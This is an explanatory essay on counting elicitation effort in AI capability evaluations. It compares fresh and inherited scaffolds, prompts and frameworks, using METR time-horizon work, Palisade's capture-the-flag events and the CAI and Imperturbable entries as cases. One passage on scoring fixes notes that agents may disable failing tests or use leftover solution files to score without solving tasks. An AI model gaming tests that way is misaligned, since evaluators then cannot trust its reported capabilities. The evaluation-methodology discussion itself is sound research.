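# Counting Inherited Scaffolds, Prompts and Community Work as Effort in AI Evaluations

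## Elicitation effort and what evaluators inherit

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, scores its answers and reports a result, usually the share of tasks completed. The result depends on the model and on how much work people put into getting its best performance after it has been trained. Evaluators call this work elicitation, and it can involve prompts, tools, agent programs or further training.

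*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the common elicitation techniques. Evaluators write prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts. They give it a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access. They have it produce several answers and choose the best, or have several copies of it criticise one another. They also embed it in a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools, manages its context (the text it can see at a given moment) and runs its steps.

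An agent is a model together with its scaffold. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) and *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) define it the same way but call the scaffold a "harness". That word can be confusing because, as Barbaste and colleagues point out, the SWE-bench "harness" is a different program that wraps a whole agent to run it against test tasks.

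An evaluator seldom writes all of this for one test. Fresh effort is the elicitation work that the evaluating team does for the current evaluation. Inherited effort is elicitation work that the evaluation reuses, whether from other people or from the same team's earlier work. For example, a prompt that the team wrote last year for an older model is inherited.

### Why readers ask about effort

A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that it could have but the setup got in the way, for example because the prompt was vague or the file-editing tool rejected valid edits. Evaluators cannot tell which from the score alone, and the setup can have a large effect. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

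The ambiguity matters most when the test is for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails at hacking tasks under a setup made with little effort, its developer may release it, and somebody with a better scaffold may then find that it hacks fairly well. This is why *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a list of recommended practices for AI developers, includes publishing enough about the scaffolding for outsiders to judge how powerful and optimized it was. Hours of work are the obvious shorthand for that, since a reader would trust a low score much more if two engineers had worked on the setup for a month than if one had spent an afternoon on it.

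But more elicitation effort does not always make the score more accurate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guidance document from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, warns that elicitation can also overfit: the evaluator tunes the setup to the particular test questions and gets an inflated score. It recommends splitting the questions into separate sets, with a few (for example, two to five) for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the reported result.

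That remedy is weaker when the evaluator inherits a scaffold. The evaluator can avoid tuning on the final set, but the scaffold's developers may already have spent a year tuning it against the same public benchmark. The evaluator's own record of hours would not include that work.

### One coding run, layer by layer

SWE-bench is a benchmark of software repair. Each task gives the agent a real problem report from a public software project, and the agent has to change the project's code to fix the problem. Suppose a small team tests a new model on it. The team picks an existing open-source scaffold, runs it through an evaluation framework that already includes the benchmark, rewrites part of the prompt, fixes two scoring errors and publishes a score. At least seven layers of work went into that score. The last column below is reconstructed from how evaluators usually obtain these parts, not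 taken from a published accounting rule.

| Layer | Its part in the run | Usual builder | In the evaluator's own hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for tool use | Makes the model good at issuing commands and reacting to their output | The model's developer | No |
| Agent loop | Asks the model for a step, carries it out, returns the output, repeats until a stopping point | The scaffold's authors | Only changes to it |
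| Tools | Let the model run commands and edit files | The scaffold's authors | Only additions and repairs |
| Prompts | Tell the model what the task is and how to act | The scaffold's authors, then the evaluator | Revisions yes, starting text no |
| Evaluation framework | Sends requests to the model, handles errors, keeps logs | A public institute or open-source project | Setup time only |
| Task integration | Gives each task a working copy of the right software and connects it to the framework | The benchmark's authors and framework contributors | Only adaptation to the team's own systems |
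| Scoring fixes | Correct tests that reject good repairs or accept bad ones | Benchmark maintainers, earlier evaluators, the present team | Only the team's own fixes |

The developer's training for tool use is hard to classify. Strictly, it is part of making the model that the evaluator receives, not part of elicitation, but it can replace elicitation. Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into the model itself, where earlier systems relied on the surrounding program for them.

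That shift may help explain the results of mini-SWE-agent, the smallest scaffold that Barbaste and colleagues studied. It has roughly 100 lines of code, but its reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark, fall in the same range as those of scaffolds a thousand times its size. (The scores are self-reported and come from different models and dates, so the comparison is loose.) If models now supply what scaffolds used to, a 100-line scaffold is poor evidence of a low-effort evaluation, because much of the effort has moved inside the developer's company, where outside evaluators have no record of the hours spent.

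Even the 100 lines of mini-SWE-agent depend on other people's work. The agent reaches the model through LiteLLM, a software library for talking to many model providers, and fills in its prompt with Jinja, a general template tool. Its only tool is bash, the standard command line. Anyone who wants to count inherited effort has to decide where to stop. It would not be sensible to count the work that went into bash, but there is no obvious line between bash and a file-editing tool that somebody recently designed for language models. The definition helps a little because it covers only elicitation work, which excludes bash but includes the editor. LiteLLM could go either way, since people wrote it for language models but not to improve their scores.

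The time evaluators spend on a task also may not match its effect on performance. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, identifies the choice of scaffold as the largest influence on overall performance. Yet a team might choose a ready-to-run scaffold in ten minutes, then spend a week rewriting the prompt with little effect. The evaluation nonprofit METR (2024) tells evaluators to use the highest-performing version of the scaffold available to them, which will often be one they inherited.

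Scoring fixes raise a different difficulty because they change the score without changing anything the agent did. They can also move the score in either direction. If a test rejects correct repairs, fixing the test raises the score. If the agent disabled a failing test or came across a solution file left in the test environment, correcting for that lowers the score. The network lists both as known ways for models to score without solving the task. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* warns that evaluators can also produce overestimates by wrongly dismissing real failures as spurious. A team's record of "elicitation hours" may well include time spent on scoring fixes, but that time is little indication of how hard the team pushed the model.

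### What a shared framework supplies

A single download can include several of these layers. Inspect, developed by UK AISI, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, are evaluation frameworks, which are software libraries that replace code evaluators would otherwise write themselves. The network says such a library covers requests to the model, agent scaffolding and tools, error handling and logging results. Both frameworks also come with a significant number of public benchmarks installed. Evaluators who use one of these benchmarks also skip most of the task integration and can start with a working test.

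The network recommends these frameworks because they reduce the risk of one-off programming errors and make it easier for other teams to repeat a result. METR similarly presented its task standard, a common format for test tasks, and the accompanying "workbench" as a way to make tasks easier to write and easier for others to use. It acknowledged that the workbench was too limited for evaluations at scale.

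Shared frameworks make hour counts harder to compare, because each new hour of work achieves more when a team starts from one. A team with a framework can spend its first day reading transcripts of failed runs and improving the prompt, while a team without one may spend its first month getting the software projects to install. If both teams report 100 hours, the first has probably done much more to draw out the model's capabilities.

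### Four questions an effort figure might answer

Suppose two teams test the same model on SWE-bench and get the same score. Team A reuses an existing scaffold and framework and spends 40 hours, all on fitting the prompts and tools to this model. Team B builds everything itself and spends 400 hours, 40 of them on the same kind of fitting. The right figure to report for Team B, 40 or 400, depends on what the reader wants to know.

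On the question of how hard the evaluators pushed this model, the two teams look about equal. Each spent 40 hours on the model's particular weaknesses, and Team B spent its other 360 hours building the kind of setup that Team A inherited. Team A may even have pushed harder, if its inherited scaffold is better than the one Team B built in a hurry.

The teams' managers would record 40 hours for one team and 400 for the other, plus computing costs. The 40-hour figure is accurate for a budget, but it would mislead a newcomer who planned to build a setup from nothing.

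The effort someone else would need to get a comparable result depends on who they are and what tools they can use. If Team A's tools are public, a competent stranger might match the result in about 40 hours. If they are private, the stranger's effort would be closer to Team B's. UK AISI notes that malicious actors differ widely in their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power, so a single figure would not fit all of them.

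To judge whether more work would raise the score, a reader needs to see how the score changed as the work went on, not just a total such as 40 or 400 hours. If the score rose quickly for 30 hours and then stayed flat for ten, more of the same work would probably add little, although a new idea might still raise it. If it was still climbing when the team stopped, the reported score is best read as a lower bound.

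If a report gives "40 hours" without explanation, readers will tend to take it as the answer to whichever of these questions they had in mind.

### Official guidance and the four positions

The network's guidance has no rule for counting inherited work or hours of any kind. The network asks evaluators to record each change they make to elicitation, the reason for it and how the results changed, and to note which settings they tried and discarded. That record would answer much of the fourth question. But agent evaluations, such as a SWE-bench run with a scaffold, are outside the guidance's scope, though the network says many of the practices apply to them too.

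Related official texts offer about the same level of guidance. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members agreed in February 2026 that evaluators should detail the elicitation they undertook, but left open which elicitation measures to prioritise. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry, lists the minimum that evaluators should disclose: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result, and conflicts of interest. The list does not include elicitation hours or the origin of the scaffold. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The network built on that draft, but its own document contains no counting rule.

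The network also cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires evaluations to be reproducible. To repeat a test, a team needs the scaffold and prompts, but does not need to know how many hours went into them. A rule for agents may still come, since UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agentic capabilities.

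Evaluators currently follow their own conventions and rarely state them, so the four positions below are mostly reconstructed from practice. The positions differ on two factual questions: whether anyone can estimate how much work outside teams did, and whether old work remains useful on a new model.

1. Count only fresh effort, the hours that the evaluating team spent on this evaluation.
2. Count the effort stock, which is fresh effort plus all the inherited effort behind the evaluation, with each hour counted once, and perhaps divide the inherited part among the evaluations that use it.
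3. Count the replacement cost, which is what a given actor would now have to spend to obtain or rebuild equivalent tooling.
4. Leave hours out, and report the setup together with a measurement of how much it added to the score.

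## Counting only the hours spent on the evaluation at hand

The narrowest of the four positions is to count only the effort spent on the evaluation at hand. If a team downloaded its scaffold, only the minutes spent installing it count. The argument given here for this rule is a reconstruction.

The rule's most obvious advantage is that a team can log the hours as it works or recover them afterwards from calendars and code history. It cannot do that for work that strangers did two years ago, so a total that included their work would be partly a guess.

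Fresh hours can also be added across projects without double counting. Suppose a lab spends 300 hours building a scaffold, then uses it in three evaluations that take another 20, 30 and 40 hours. If the lab logs the scaffold as its own project, its records will show the correct total of 390 hours. If each evaluation instead reported all the work behind it, the three figures would be 320, 330 and 340, which add up to 990 because each includes the scaffold.

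The best argument for the rule is probably that it suits evaluators who must decide, as they often do, whether to spend another week on a model or publish the score they have. Let S(K, h) be the score a team reaches with inherited tools K and h fresh hours of work. The team should weigh another 40-hour week against the likely gain, S(K, h + 40) − S(K, h). Stopping now would not recover the effort already put into K, so that effort should not affect the decision. K itself does affect the size of the gain, since a week spent improving a good scaffold may achieve more or less than a week spent on a bad one.

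A little more work can improve results a lot, even with recent models. In one set of optimization tasks from 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to work out a hidden judge's taste in poems from a limited number of scores. Its final result roughly doubled when the experimenters added a short general-purpose prompt and had a fresh copy of the agent take over each time the old one submitted an answer. A more complex scaffold, in which one agent managed several others, did not help.

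### Reported weeks at METR and Palisade

METR gives a figure for the fresh effort behind its best-known measurement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The paper reports that OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the most elicitation, around 2–3 engineer-weeks each, or about 80–120 hours assuming a 40-hour week. All the other models used the same scaffolding with at most minor changes. The team calls its elicitation effort limited and its results a reasonable lower bound.

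The figure is informative for o1 because a reader can see roughly what the engineers spent those weeks on. The model seemed to struggle with tools and with feedback from its environment, so METR replaced its usual basic scaffold with one called triframe. In triframe, the model writes a plan and proposes six possible commands, three that are based on the plan and three that are not. It then scores each command twice, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average score.

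The figure is less informative about models that received no such attention. METR tested the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same basic scaffold as the original, so the fresh effort on it was close to zero. The newer version reached a time horizon of about 29 minutes, against 18 for the original. Most of the difference presumably came from the better model, but the newer version also benefited from whatever METR's engineers had built into the scaffold while working on its predecessor. A table of fresh hours would make it look as if nobody had tried to elicit the newer version's capabilities.

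Palisade Research, a group that studies the hacking abilities of AI systems, reported a similar figure for InterCode-CTF, a cybersecurity benchmark of 100 high-school-level "capture the flag" puzzles. In each puzzle, the agent has to break into or decode something to find a hidden string, the flag. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 in the original 2023 tests, and Google DeepMind later reported 24 of 81 for Gemini 1.0. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) removed 15 puzzles that their agents could not fairly attempt, most because they relied on internet resources no longer available, and solved 81 of the remaining 85. A version that used only GPT-4o solved 79, or 92%. Petrov and Volkov (2025) reported in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* that the 92% result took five weeks of work.

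They do not say how many people worked during those weeks, so the figure is not comparable with METR's engineer-weeks. It could mean 200 hours or several times that. Fresh hours are easy to record only if teams agree on what to record.

The InterCode-CTF work shows why the rule suits decisions about whether to continue. Turtayev and colleagues plotted their success rate week by week, and it rose steadily, so they had good reason to keep going. They also recorded what they changed. GPT-4o started at 26 of 85 puzzles with one attempt each. Allowing ten attempts at each puzzle, with no redesign, raised that to 43, which took computing time but very little labour. ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes out a thought before each action, reached 83%. A planning step and more turns accounted for most of the remaining improvement.

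Much of this was inherited. The team started from InterCode's own scaffold, took ReAct from a published paper and ran the agent on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. When they changed one component of the finished agent at a time, the scaffold change that hurt most was removing OpenAI's "Structured Output" feature, which makes the model reply in a fixed format. Without it the agent solved 73 puzzles instead of 81, whereas it still solved 78 without the planning step. Palisade only had to switch the feature on, because OpenAI's engineers had already built it. (A gap of five puzzles in 85 could be partly chance, and the team suspected that some of the answers were in the models' training data.)

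So five weeks is a reasonable estimate of the work Palisade added, but not of the work needed to get from nothing to 92%. The same caution applies to the re-test that inspired it. In 2024, Google's Project Zero ran its Project Naptime agent on Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Turtayev and colleagues report that this raised the score from 5% to 100% on buffer overflow tasks and from 24% to 76% on advanced memory corruption. These models and benchmarks are now outdated, but at the time both re-tests were strong evidence that low published scores had come partly from weak setups.

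### The AI vs. Humans competition

In March 2025 Palisade and Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training platform, held AI vs. Humans, an event whose entrants put in very different amounts of fresh effort. AI agents and human teams had 48 hours to try the same 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). Palisade chose challenges that an agent could solve without connecting to another computer, and aimed for a difficulty at which its own earlier agent would solve about half. The $7,500 prize pool would not have paid ordinary wages for the hours spent on the largest reported effort.

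Petrov and Volkov list seven AI agents. The hours and starting points in the table come from the entrants' descriptions, where they gave any.

| Agent | Solved, of 20 | Overall rank | Reported hours | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 | About 500 | Its developers' own scaffold |
| Palisade Claude Code | 19 | 21 | None given | Off-the-shelf Claude Code with a prompt for such challenges |
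| FCT | 19 | 30 | None given | Not described |
| Imperturbable | 19 | 33 | 17 | EnIGMA with some modifications, and Claude Code |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 | None given | Not described |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 | None given | Not described |
| Palisade React&Plan | 14 | 66 | None given for this event | Palisade's InterCode-CTF agent |

The organizers' counts differ slightly. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) mentions eight AI teams, five of which solved 19 challenges.

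The ranks are weak evidence of effort, because speed broke ties between teams. Anthropic reports that its own entry solved 19 and finished 30th, which matches FCT's row in the table. The entry started 32 minutes late because the researcher responsible was moving into a new apartment. Anthropic estimates that if it had started on time, it would have finished 22nd overall and first among the AI teams.

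CAI and Imperturbable got the same score, but CAI took about 500 hours and Imperturbable took 17. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* contrasts CAI's time with "just 17 hours" for Imperturbable. A reader could easily conclude that 17 hours of work is enough to build an agent this good, and that CAI's developers wasted 483 hours.

### What the 17 hours rested on

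Imperturbable's developer spent the 17 hours on agent design. The developer said most of the prompt changes were meant to stop the model from guessing flags, make it inspect a challenge carefully before choosing a strategy, and point it to tools that are easier for language models to use. They also wrote separate prompts for cryptography and reverse engineering and revised them after seeing how they worked.

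Those prompts controlled software that other people had spent far longer building. Researchers published EnIGMA, a scaffold for hacking tasks, in 2024. It lets the model use interactive tools, and it had solved 72 of the 100 InterCode-CTF puzzles before Imperturbable's developer modified it. Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, already had a working loop for reading files, running commands and reacting to errors. Both used models that their developers had trained to write code and use tools. The 17 hours exclude all of this earlier work, as the fresh-effort rule requires.

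In the notation above, the competition measured S(K, 17), where K includes EnIGMA and Claude Code. The claim that 17 hours suffices is about S(0, 17), the score someone would get in 17 hours with no inherited tools, and nobody in the competition tried working without them.

Seventeen hours is too low a figure for someone who starts with nothing, but Palisade's Claude Code entry suggests that it may be much too high for someone who already has a suitable product. That agent was off-the-shelf Claude Code with a prompt for capture-the-flag challenges, and it also solved 19. Palisade did not report how many hours it spent on the agent, but the description suggests there were few.

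CAI's developers also built on existing work. *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) reports that they ran their tests on Kali Linux and chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the competitions because it had done best in their earlier comparison of models. *CAI Fluency* (2025), a guide to the framework, adds that CAI uses Phoenix, an existing open-source program, to log what the agents do. In the comparison of models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved 19 of 23 challenges with just one system prompt and one tool, a Linux command line. The developers maintain that more elaborate agent designs do dramatically better than minimal ones, but a good model with a command line could evidently solve most challenges of moderate difficulty.

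Another possible explanation for the four-way tie at 19 is that the top agents all relied on Claude and their scaffolds made little difference on these challenges. CAI ran on a Claude model, two of the others used Claude Code, and FCT appears to have been Anthropic's own entry. None of the entrants' figures include the hours spent training Claude.

### How far the comparison can go

A score of 19 out of 20 is close to the ceiling, so an agent much better than Imperturbable's could have solved only one more challenge. That challenge was unusually hard. Anthropic says every AI team failed it and only about 14% of the human teams solved it. The tie is therefore weak evidence that the agents were equally capable, and CAI might have been much stronger.

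The hours are also self-reported, and nobody checked them against logs. Imperturbable's figure covers "agent design" and CAI's covers a custom scaffold, but either could include or omit testing, reading and failed experiments. People also did some work during the event. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe their setup as mostly autonomous "with minimal human supervision", and it is unclear whether they counted the time spent supervising.

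A larger problem is that the 500 hours went into a general security framework rather than this one event. CAI has separate agents for attacking systems, defending them and finding bugs that companies pay to hear about. In a week of tests on Hack The Box's platform, CAI's developers reached the top 30 in Spain. In another week-long exercise, people without a security background used it to report six vulnerabilities. The developers later entered CAI, with a different model, in a 48-hour contest on industrial control systems (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025).

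By the strict definition, most of the 500 hours may not be fresh effort. If CAI's developers built the framework for general use and then brought it to the competition, much of that effort was inherited from their own earlier work. Their fresh effort would be the time they spent preparing the framework for these 20 challenges, which nobody reported. Comparing 500 with 17 compares the effort of building a tool with the effort of adapting one. Assigning part of the 500 hours to this event would require amortizing them, which the fresh-effort rule is meant to avoid.

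### A harder test at Cyber Apocalypse

A week later, Palisade invited the AI teams to Cyber Apocalypse, Hack The Box's large annual competition, for which 8,129 teams registered. Its 62 challenges covered many more areas of security and left room for the agents' scores to differ. CAI solved 20, while Palisade's Claude Code agent, which had tied with CAI at 19 a week earlier, solved 5. An agent that Palisade built on the coding tool Aider solved 3, and React&Plan solved 2.

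A serious confound weakens this as evidence that CAI's extra hours mattered. About two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with an external machine, and Petrov and Volkov explain that Palisade had not designed its scaffold for that. That left about 21 challenges that Palisade's agent could properly attempt. If all five of its solves came from those, and it had done equally well on the rest, it would have solved about 15. That is still below CAI's 20, but the estimate is far too rough to show that CAI was better on equal terms.

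CAI's developers upgraded its architecture between the two events, which added hours that they did not report separately. They also stopped the agents after three hours, when CAI was in 22nd place, and it fell to 859th as other teams kept playing. With more time it might have solved more than 20.

Still, the confound partly reflects development hours, because somebody has to spend time building a scaffold's ability to deal with external machines. Palisade's agent inherited a great deal from Claude Code, but its setup did not cover most of this competition. The gap had made no difference in the first event, where every challenge ran locally. Adding the missing part might have taken Palisade an afternoon or a month, and the two events don't show which.

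Imperturbable, the agent with 17 reported hours, did not take part in Cyber Apocalypse, so it never faced CAI on the harder challenges. Later events have not isolated the effect of tooling either. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that the median solve came 26 hours into a competition in 2024 and 13.8 hours in 2026. The challenges, entrants, preparation and tools all changed between those years, and the data cannot separate their effects.

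### The defenders' reply

Someone who favours counting only fresh hours can accept all of this and still hold that the 17-hour figure was correct and that readers misused it. On this view, the figure measures marginal effort, the time one developer spent getting from EnIGMA and Claude Code to an agent that solved 19 challenges. A security team that already has both tools and is deciding whether to enter a similar contest needs exactly that number. Adding the unknown hours that EnIGMA's developers and Anthropic's engineers spent would make the figure less accurate and no more useful to the team.

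The reply works only if the evaluator names the starting point along with the hours. "17 hours" should become "17 hours, starting from EnIGMA and Claude Code", preferably with the versions and the model. METR's figure for the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet would become "minor changes to a scaffold developed on the original version", which would no longer suggest neglect. The CAI entry would need two lines, one for building the framework and one for preparing it for the event.

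This takes an evaluator a sentence or two and prevents the worst misreading, but readers still can't tell how much the inherited tools contributed to the score. A developer who spent 17 hours improving an agent that already solved 19 challenges would report the same hours, starting point and final score as one whose agent initially solved only 10.

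## Counting all the work behind an agent and sharing it across model versions

Suppose two teams test the same model with identical copies of a scaffold. One team spent 500 hours building it and the other downloaded it yesterday. Their results will differ only by chance, because the model has the same prompts and tools in both tests. If each team reports only its own hours, one will report 500 and the other almost none. Those figures accurately describe how the teams spent their time, but a reader who wants to know how hard the model was pushed in each test would wrongly distrust the result from the downloaded copy.

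This is the main argument for counting the effort stock, fresh and inherited effort together. As a formula:

E = Σ h(p), summed over every distinct piece of elicitation work p that the evaluation uses,

where h(p) is the number of hours people spent on that piece. If one week of experiments produced both a prompt and a planning step, the week counts once. If the team deleted a tool before the test, the hours spent on the tool drop out. Failed experiments are harder to classify, since a discarded tool may have taught its developers what to build instead. It seems reasonable to count them, because a team's record of its own fresh hours would normally include its failures too.

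Evaluators rarely defend this position, but some reason as if they held it. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it also tried a simple scaffold with "autocompaction", which shortens the agent's history when it runs out of room. That scaffold seemed to do worse than METR's main one, and METR's explanation was that it "has seen much less iteration". METR presumably did most of the iteration on its main scaffold while testing earlier models, so its explanation depends on that work still helping the new one.

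### Dividing a cost among its users

Counting the full stock of work can overstate the effort behind a single evaluation. If a lab builds a scaffold in 500 hours and uses it to evaluate ten models, it has spent an average of 50 hours per model on the scaffold. Accountants handle this by amortization, which means dividing a cost among everything that uses the asset. If N evaluations use work that took E hours in total, the amortized share of each is E/N.

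Dividing the work of building a scaffold among the ten models doesn't reduce the benefit to each, because every model runs in the whole scaffold. Similarly, selling more copies of a textbook spreads the work of writing it over more students, but each student still gets the whole book. The amortized share therefore measures the work per evaluation, but it is a poor measure of how hard anyone pushed a particular model.

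The share also changes after the tests are finished. If the lab tests an eleventh model, the share falls for the first ten. For a popular open-source scaffold with thousands of users, the share would be close to zero, so the most heavily developed tools could appear to involve the least effort.

In a hypothetical example, a lab spends 500 hours building a scaffold for the first version of a model. It then spends 20 hours porting the scaffold to each of four later versions, for example by rewriting prompts and repairing tool calls that the new version formats differently. By the time it tests the fifth version, the lab has worked 500 + 4 × 20 = 580 hours.

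For the fifth version, fresh effort is 20 hours and the stock is 580, so the amortized share is 580/5 = 116 hours. The lab could instead divide only the original 500 hours and add each version's own porting time, which would give 100 hours for the first version and 120 for each of the others. Both methods are defensible as bookkeeping, and the shares add up to 580 either way.

### Adding stocks together

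Stocks cannot be added in this way. If the lab publishes the stock with each evaluation, it will report 500, 520, 540, 560 and 580 hours. Adding these figures gives 2,700 hours, although the lab worked only 580. The total counts the original 500 hours five times, which accounts for 2,500 of the 2,700.

The error would matter to a funder or a government that wanted to know how much labour a whole field spends on elicitation. To combine two stocks correctly, one has to subtract the work they share:

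total = E₁ + E₂ − overlap.

The evaluations of versions four and five share 560 hours of work, so the total is 560 + 580 − 560 = 580 hours. A reader who saw only the two published figures would not know about the overlap, and could conclude only that the total was between 580 and 1,140 hours. Evaluators can prevent this by listing each component and the hours spent on it, so that readers can recognise a scaffold that appears in both lists.

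Within one lab's series, fresh effort is the difference between one version's stock and the next. The fifth figure is 20 hours higher than the fourth, so the lab spent 20 hours on the fifth version. This works as long as the lab has only added to its scaffold. If it has also thrown parts away, the difference will be too small.

### Letting old work lose value

A stock of 580 hours counts every hour in full for the fifth version, though some of that work was probably more useful for the model it was meant for. For example, a line in the prompt that stopped the first version from guessing file names does nothing for a model that never guesses them.

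A simple correction is to let a fixed share of the stock lose its value at each version change. If the share is 30%, the formula is

S(t) = 0.7·S(t−1) + f(t),

where S(t) is the stock of still-useful hours at version t (here S stands for hours, not for a score) and f(t) is the fresh effort on that version. Economists use the same kind of formula to estimate a country's stock of machinery: they take last year's stock, subtract wear and add new investment.

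The stock falls from 500 hours to 370 at the second version, 279 at the third, 215 at the fourth and about 171 at the fifth. Of those 171 hours, about 120 remain from the original build and about 51 from the porting. If the lab kept spending 20 hours per version, the stock would eventually settle at 20/0.3, or about 67 hours, however much work had gone into the original scaffold.

| Figure for the fifth version | Hours | Question it answers |
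|---|---|---|
| Fresh effort | 20 | How much work did this evaluation add? |
| Amortized share | 116 | What did each of the five evaluations cost on average? |
| Effort stock | 580 | How much elicitation work is behind this agent? |
| Stock after losses | 171 | How much of that work still helps, if 30% loses its value at each version? |

The 30% loss per version is invented, like the rest of the example, and the result depends heavily on it. With a 10% loss per version, the fifth version would have about 397 useful hours behind it, and with a 50% loss about 69. The formula would give the full 580 if no work ever lost its value, and 20, the same as fresh effort, if all inherited work did. So anyone who uses fresh hours to measure how hard the lab pushed the model is in effect assuming that none of the inherited work still helps.

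A single rate is also crude because components lose their usefulness at different speeds. A tool for running shell commands may stay useful for years, while a prompt written to correct one model's recurring mistakes may be useless for the next model. A lab could give each component its own rate, but it would then be guessing several numbers instead of one.

### METR's agents from 2024 to 2026

In METR's time-horizon measurements, much as in the invented lab, a few scaffolds serve dozens of models. In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues list the scaffold that ran each model. METR's evaluation of GPT-4.5, its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its February 2026 comparison of scaffolds cover some of the later models. An earlier set of agents comes from a March 2024 METR study. The dates from August to December 2025 come from the list of updates in METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time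 Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

| Date | Models | Scaffold | Elicitation work on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | Four, from "basic" to "all tools + RM" | Scaffolds represent roughly a year of development |
| March 2025 | Ten models, from GPT-3 to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Modular | 2–3 engineer-weeks on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, minor changes at most for the others |
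| March 2025 | o1-preview | Duet | No separate figure |
| March 2025 | o1 | Triframe | 2–3 engineer-weeks |
| Early 2025 | GPT-4.5 | A scaffold optimized for o1 | Reuse of the o1 work |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Triframe | Reuse of the o1 work |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR's "mainline" scaffold | Larger token budget, trials of two other scaffolds |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Preliminary trial of Triframe, which did worse |

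METR calls Modular and ReAct very similar, and they could almost share a row. In both, the model issues a command, sees the result and repeats. The "basic" agent of 2024 also worked this way, with Bash and Python as its only tools. It is unclear how much of the older code survived in the newer scaffolds. If METR's engineers rewrote the loop from scratch but knew from experience what to avoid, they still benefited from the hours spent on the older code, though comparing the code would not show it.

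METR says it originally developed Triframe for o1-preview, although the 2025 paper lists Duet for that model and Triframe for o1. Two years later, nobody outside METR can say exactly which model's engineering time went into which scaffold. Summaries by other organisations leave out even more of this history. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* says only that METR "slightly modified" its usual scaffold for o1 and o1-preview, which gives little hint that o1 had received two or three weeks of an engineer's time.

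The fresh-effort rule would give GPT-5 very few hours, since METR ran it in a scaffold that already existed, and amortization would also give it few. By January 2026, METR had published time horizons for 33 models under its original method. Dividing the 160–240 hours that went into o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet among all 33 gives each roughly five to seven hours. The true total is higher, because this leaves out the initial work on Modular and everything after the 2025 paper. But a per-model share understates the work GPT-5 used, because it ran in all of Triframe, with the planning step and the scoring of alternative commands that METR had designed for o1.

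The new work on each model is harder to estimate. For a typical model, METR sets up access, then uses a small set of development tasks to choose among existing scaffolds and fix spurious failures. It then runs the agent about 1,000 times on a separate set of tasks and checks the results for cheating. This takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time, but much of that goes to dealing with broken infrastructure and reviewing runs, so elicitation could account for a small part of it. The tracker's list of updates includes a date for each new model but not the hours spent on it.

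Choosing a scaffold may take little time, but it is still elicitation. In preliminary tests, METR found that GPT-5 did better with Triframe and Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct. An evaluator with only one of the two scaffolds would have got a lower result for one of the models. METR could choose because it already had both, an advantage that a record of new hours would leave out. The rejected scaffold is also hard to count in the stock of earlier work, because it was not used in the final test but having it available helped METR find the better one.

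The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max describes routine work to adapt METR's scaffold to a new interface. OpenAI's newer programming interface could not return several answers to a single request, so the scaffold used more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) for each action. METR therefore allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget it had ever used, though raising the limit beyond about 5 million made little difference. If effort is counted in hours, raising the limit might add only ten minutes of an engineer's time, even though it could multiply the cost of running the test.

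METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance, which it did not verify, that the company had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. If METR's evaluators used anything OpenAI had shared, the hours spent developing it belong in the stock, and only OpenAI could supply that number.

Inherited work sometimes leaves the stock. In January 2026, METR announced that it had moved its evaluations from Vivaria, the platform it built in 2023, to Inspect, UK AISI's framework. Whatever elicitation work was built into Vivaria stopped contributing to new evaluations, and other people's work on Inspect replaced it. The switch was close to neutral overall, though GPT-4o and o3 had scored somewhat higher under Vivaria on the old tasks. A lab that keeps a running total of hours without subtracting retired work would overstate its stock.

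The work needed for porting also influenced which models METR measured again. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed significant changes to the scaffold, and used their old estimates in the new trend line. The long-run trend therefore combines results from two sets of tools, and the accumulated work behind its early points differs from that behind its recent ones.

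### How far upstream to count

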